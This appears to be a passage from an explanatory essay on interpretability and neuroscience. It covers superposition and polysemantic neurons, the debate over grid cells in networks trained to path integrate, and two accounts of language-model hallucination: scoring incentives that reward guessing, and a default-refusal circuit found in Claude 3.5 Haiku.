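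If each feature is present a tenth of the time, independently of the other, the average squared error is 0.09 for the network that stores one feature and 0.02 for the network that stores both. If each is present half the time, the errors are 0.25 and 0.5 respectively. In this invented case, the network that stores both features has the lower error when each feature is present less than a third of the time.

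Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover the features. The features differed in importance, and the output layer replaced negative values with zero. When features were usually present, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

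Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so when one feature is present, each of its neighbours gets a reading of 0.31. The other two features get negative readings, which the output layer removes. The network can also remove the 0.31 by subtracting a small constant from every reading, though this makes the features that are present look slightly weaker. Spaces with more dimensions can hold many more features in this way, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

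Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied when sharing is the best solution for a related network. According to a survey, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the answer depends on

E[*f*⁴] / E[*f*²]²,

where *f* is the value of a feature whose average is zero. The ratio is large if the feature is usually close to zero and occasionally far from it. Above 3, the value for a bell curve, features of middling importance should share dimensions. Below 3, each feature should get a whole dimension or none. For a feature that is usually 0 and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1, the ratio is one divided by the probability that it isn't 0. Sharing then requires the feature to be present less than a third of the time, the same condition as in the simpler example.

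This is an optimality explanation, like Parker's account of dung flies, and it correctly predicts how the solution changes when the features become rarer. Elhage and colleagues also looked inside their networks and found the predicted arrangement, but they said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

### Sharing neurons by accident

Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. Their network was similar, but it had more neurons than features. They trained it on one feature at a time, with a penalty on activity that encouraged it to use few neurons for each.

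Before training, the weights are random, so each feature affects some neurons slightly more than others. Training strengthens a useful weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Suppose each step adds 10% to a weight and then subtracts 0.02. A weight of 0.3 grows to 0.31, but a weight of 0.1 shrinks to 0.09. The largest weight keeps growing and the others disappear, so a single neuron ends up representing the feature.

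Two features may start out with their largest weights on the same neuron. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, each with a one in 1,000 chance of such a collision, so about five collisions should occur. In about half of them, both features push the neuron in the same direction. They then interfere with each other, and the neuron cannot keep representing both. In the other half, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The output layer can separate these signals, so both features stay, and the network ends up with two or three polysemantic neurons although it has 900 more neurons than features. In the experiments, the number of shared neurons closely matched this kind of calculation.

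Sharing a neuron doesn't benefit this network, but it does no harm either, because the two features never occur together. The sharing resembles a gene that spreads by chance in a small population, so it would be a mistake to ask what it is for.

A reader of the report objected that accidental sharing might largely disappear if features often occurred together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely do. That seems right, but it also makes the two accounts harder to separate, because the same rarity lets a network compress features with little loss, in a way that looks deliberate. The researchers also conceded that modern networks seldom use the penalty on activity. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later paper by Lecomte's group, showed that noise in the neurons could have a similar effect.

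A neuron shared by two features with weights of opposite sign looks the same in both toy networks, so we can't tell from its weights why it is shared. Changing the number of neurons in the layer would be more informative. If features share neurons only for lack of space, sharing should stop once there are as many neurons as features, whereas accidental sharing should continue until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, which is 10,000 neurons for 100 features.

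### Which account fits large models

Researchers can't easily run that test on a language model, because nobody knows how many features it has. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that researchers can measure superposition exactly only in toy models, where they choose the features themselves. Shi and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no one had yet measured how much lack of space, accident and other causes each contribute in a trained model.

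One of those other causes is rotation. A network might give each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others but at an angle to the network's neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features even though the features don't overlap. There may also be less to explain than it seems. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction form a coherent pattern about as often as those that most strongly activate a trained neuron, which suggests that people can find a theme in many collections of text.

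A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may be responding to the word "bank" rather than combining two concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found this effect in models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Some of the overlap that researchers had attributed to compression therefore reflects a shared word. This removes some of the evidence for the compression account but doesn't refute it.

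The account has had some success with other predictions. If feature directions spread out evenly in a layer of width *m*, their squared overlaps average 1/*m*, so errors from interference should halve when the width doubles. In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested this on openly available language models and estimated that loss falls as 1/*m* to the power 0.91, close to the predicted 1/*m*. But they examined only the final part of the network, which produces token probabilities, and counted each token as a feature, so their result provides little evidence about the polysemantic neurons in the middle layers.

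Another prediction is that superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. If features overlap, an attacker can make many small changes that all add to the same wrong feature. In the toy networks of Elhage's group, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis used toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and found that changing either superposition or vulnerability changed the other.

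Evidence from larger networks is mixed. Gorton and Lewis could reconstruct the activations of robust image classifiers more accurately from a small number of features, as one might expect if those classifiers had less superposition. But Leonard Bereska and colleagues used a different method to estimate the number of features and found that it could rise as networks became more robust. The two results are hard to reconcile because both depend on how well the researchers' tools recover a network's features.

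### Grid cells and the task of tracking position

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a part of the mammalian brain involved in memory and navigation. Each one fires when the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The cells come in groups called modules. Cells in the same module have the same lattice, shifted by a different amount for each cell, and the lattice spacing differs between modules.

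Several groups claimed that a network will develop grid cells if it is simply trained on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) set out to explain mathematically why networks trained on navigation develop them. The first highlight of their later paper in *Neuron* is that networks trained to path integrate, with firing rates that can't be negative, develop hexagonal grid cells. If so, the task would explain the cells, and their resemblance to the brain's grid cells would be evidence that the brain's are for path integration too.

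In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested this by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to calculate the resulting position. Most learned to do this with an error below 10 cm. Few developed anything like a grid cell, even though the researchers counted a network as a possible success if just one unit passed the threshold.

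Whether grids developed depended on the form in which the network had to output its position. Grids appeared when each output unit had a preferred place with a ring of reduced activity around it, and mostly with one particular formula for that ring. They did not appear when the network output coordinates, or when each unit preferred one place and its activity just fell with distance along a bell curve. These output units stand in for place cells, neurons that fire in one or a few places, but real place cells have no such ring. When the researchers gave the output units several preferred places and a range of widths, as in the brain, the networks still tracked position well but the grids disappeared.

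The reason lies in the waves that make up the target pattern. For a narrow bell curve minus an equally large wide one, the strength of the wave with frequency *k* is proportional to

exp(−σ₁²*k*²/2) − exp(−σ₂²*k*²/2),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the widths of the two curves. At frequency zero the terms cancel, and at high frequencies both vanish, so the strongest wave lies in between. With widths of 12 cm and 24 cm, it repeats about every 78 cm. Doubling both widths doubles that distance. A single bell curve has its strongest component at frequency zero, which is no pattern at all.

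The researchers who chose the target therefore also chose the grid's spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the spacing grew with the width of the target and that almost every network had only one spacing, whereas an animal has several modules, each with its own spacing. They also found that earlier papers had described one formula for the target but used another in their code, and that the choice of formula made a large difference.

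In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied that these results were entirely consistent with their theory, because it correctly predicted when grids would and wouldn't appear. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that this conceded the main point, because the theory is about the target pattern, not path integration. Sorscher's own group had shown that a simple network could develop grids from such targets without any velocity information.

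This seems a decisive objection to the original functional claim, because the task is neither necessary nor sufficient for grids to develop. The theory of target patterns may still be right about what produces grids in these networks, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks inside the range where it predicts grids often failed to develop them. Two runs with identical settings but different random starting weights could also give different results.

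The two sides also disagreed about whether plain bell-curve targets could produce a lattice. Sorscher's group released code in which these targets produced one, though it was square. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used a more complicated network and switched off half of the relevant units at random during training, a technique called dropout. With little or no dropout, the lattices vanished but the network tracked position as well as before. A separate study, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), compared two of the theory's assumptions with recordings of real place cells and found that neither was likely to be true.

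However, activity in the trained networks predicted recordings from mice almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this is weak evidence about grid cells. Networks whose activity varied in more dimensions made better predictions, perhaps because the regression had more patterns to combine. Other researchers later found the same relationship for macaque vision and human hearing.

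### What grid cells are for

Separate evidence from the brain supports the view that grid cells are for path integration. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) describes an experiment in which removing a type of receptor disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration. The proposed mechanism is also well supported. In it, a bump of activity moves around a sheet of connected neurons as the animal moves, pushed along by companion cells that respond to both place and direction. The connections researchers have estimated between these cells and the grid cells match the model.

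Knowing what the cells are for doesn't explain why the brain does the job in this way. Suppose an animal has to keep track of 15 positions along a corridor, numbered from 0 to 14. With one cell per position, it needs 15 cells. It could instead use eight cells in two modules, one with three cells whose activity repeats every three positions and one with five cells whose activity repeats every five. At position 7, cell 1 is active in the first module and cell 2 in the second, because these are the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and by 5. One step forward activates cell 2 in the first module and cell 3 in the second, which together identify position 8.

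Eight cells can now distinguish places that would otherwise require 15, by the same arithmetic that lets remainders identify the answer to a modular addition. Updating is also easy, because a step forward always activates the next cell in each module. If each cell instead fired at an arbitrary set of places, the animal would need a separate rule for every combination of active cells.

Dorrell and Whittington conclude that neither half of this explanation works alone. Theories that require only an efficient code often predict place cells. Those that predict hexagons don't produce modules of shifted copies. Such modules make the code less efficient but path integration much simpler. Models match the brain most closely when they combine path integration, an accurate code that a non-linear reader can use, and biological limits such as the energy cost of firing. Even these models don't fully explain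 the companion cells.

Researchers kept the functional account but added internal constraints to it, since they no longer treated the task as a sufficient explanation. They learned which constraints they needed partly by working out why the earlier networks had produced grids.

### False statements and the reward for guessing

Language models sometimes make false statements with apparent confidence. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, attributed this to how developers train and test models. Part of their argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that has learned the probabilities of its training text well will get at least roughly the same share of these facts wrong as the share that appears only once in that text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the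 model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The rest of the argument is about why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. Developers who try to raise these scores will favour models that guess.

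Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence above which a model should answer. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. Guessing with 60% confidence then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, while answering with 80% confidence scores 0.2.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models on a test of short factual questions. One declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The other declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by right answers alone puts the first model slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. This supports the claim that tests reward guessing, but it doesn't show that the tests caused the first model to guess, since the two models differed in other ways too.

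### A default refusal

Earlier in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had traced a mechanism behind some false statements in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person. One group of features, which leads the model to say that it can't answer, was active by default. Another group responded to familiar names and suppressed the first. The model answered basketball for Jordan because his name switched off the refusal, which stayed on for Batkin.

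The researchers tested this by activating the familiar-name features during the question about Batkin, and the model made up an answer instead of declining. The same circuit may explain how false statements arise without intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model evidently lacked the information to answer correctly.

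Researchers had described this circuit months before Kalai's group published the incentive account, so the account did not lead anyone to it. It would also have been a poor guide, because someone who knew only that tests reward guessing would hardly expect a model to decline to answer by default. The circuit makes more sense if developers also train models to admit ignorance, as Anthropic does, and if that training only partly overcomes the tendency to produce a plausible continuation.

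Work by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, first released in 2024, supports this two-stage history. Using tools fitted to Gemma 2 before its chat training, they found features for known and unknown names. Changing activations along the same directions in the chat version altered how often it declined to answer. Chat training apparently connected an existing way of recognising names to refusal, a new behaviour. Recognising names presumably helped the model predict text, so the recogniser and the refusal may have different selected effects.

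The two explanations mostly answer different questions. Kalai's account is about why errors are common and why developers keep producing models that make them, while the circuit account is about what happens inside one model when it answers one question and declines another. The same incentives could apply to a model without a default refusal, and a model with this circuit could make fewer errors if its threshold for treating a name as familiar were higher.

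The two explanations do suggest one different prediction. Kalai's result about birthdays depends on how often a fact appears in the training text, while the circuit depends on how familiar the name is. A researcher could compare equally rare facts about famous and obscure people. If the circuit is important, the model should make more false statements about the famous people and decline to answer more often about the obscure ones. To test the incentives directly, a researcher could train two copies of a model with different penalties for wrong answers, then check whether the familiar-name features suppress refusal less readily in the copy with the heavier penalty.

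### Which accounts led to a mechanism

The space-saving account of polysemantic neurons has been the most useful guide. In toy networks, it led researchers to look for a specific arrangement of directions, which they found. In large models, it encouraged them to look for features as directions that many neurons share. They did this with sparse dictionaries, which describe each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Anthropic's researchers used a related method to trace the refusal circuit.

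That success supports the account less than it may appear to, because a sparse dictionary could also recover features that lie at an angle to the neurons but don't overlap. Shi and colleagues also report that dictionaries whose directions barely move from their random starting points can score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. The interventions on Claude are much better evidence for the refusal circuit than the fact that its features are easy to describe.

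Researchers corrected the functional account of grid cells after finding a mechanism. Once they knew that the target pattern set the spacing of the lattice, they could no longer attribute the spacing to the task. The incentive account of false statements makes few claims about what happens inside a model, so it has neither led to a mechanism nor needed to be corrected because of one.

In the grid-cell dispute, unlike the others, researchers could also remove the supposed purpose and see whether the cells remained, by training a network on the same targets without a velocity signal. The equivalent test for polysemantic neurons would be to give a language model more neurons than it has features, but nobody yet knows how many that would take.
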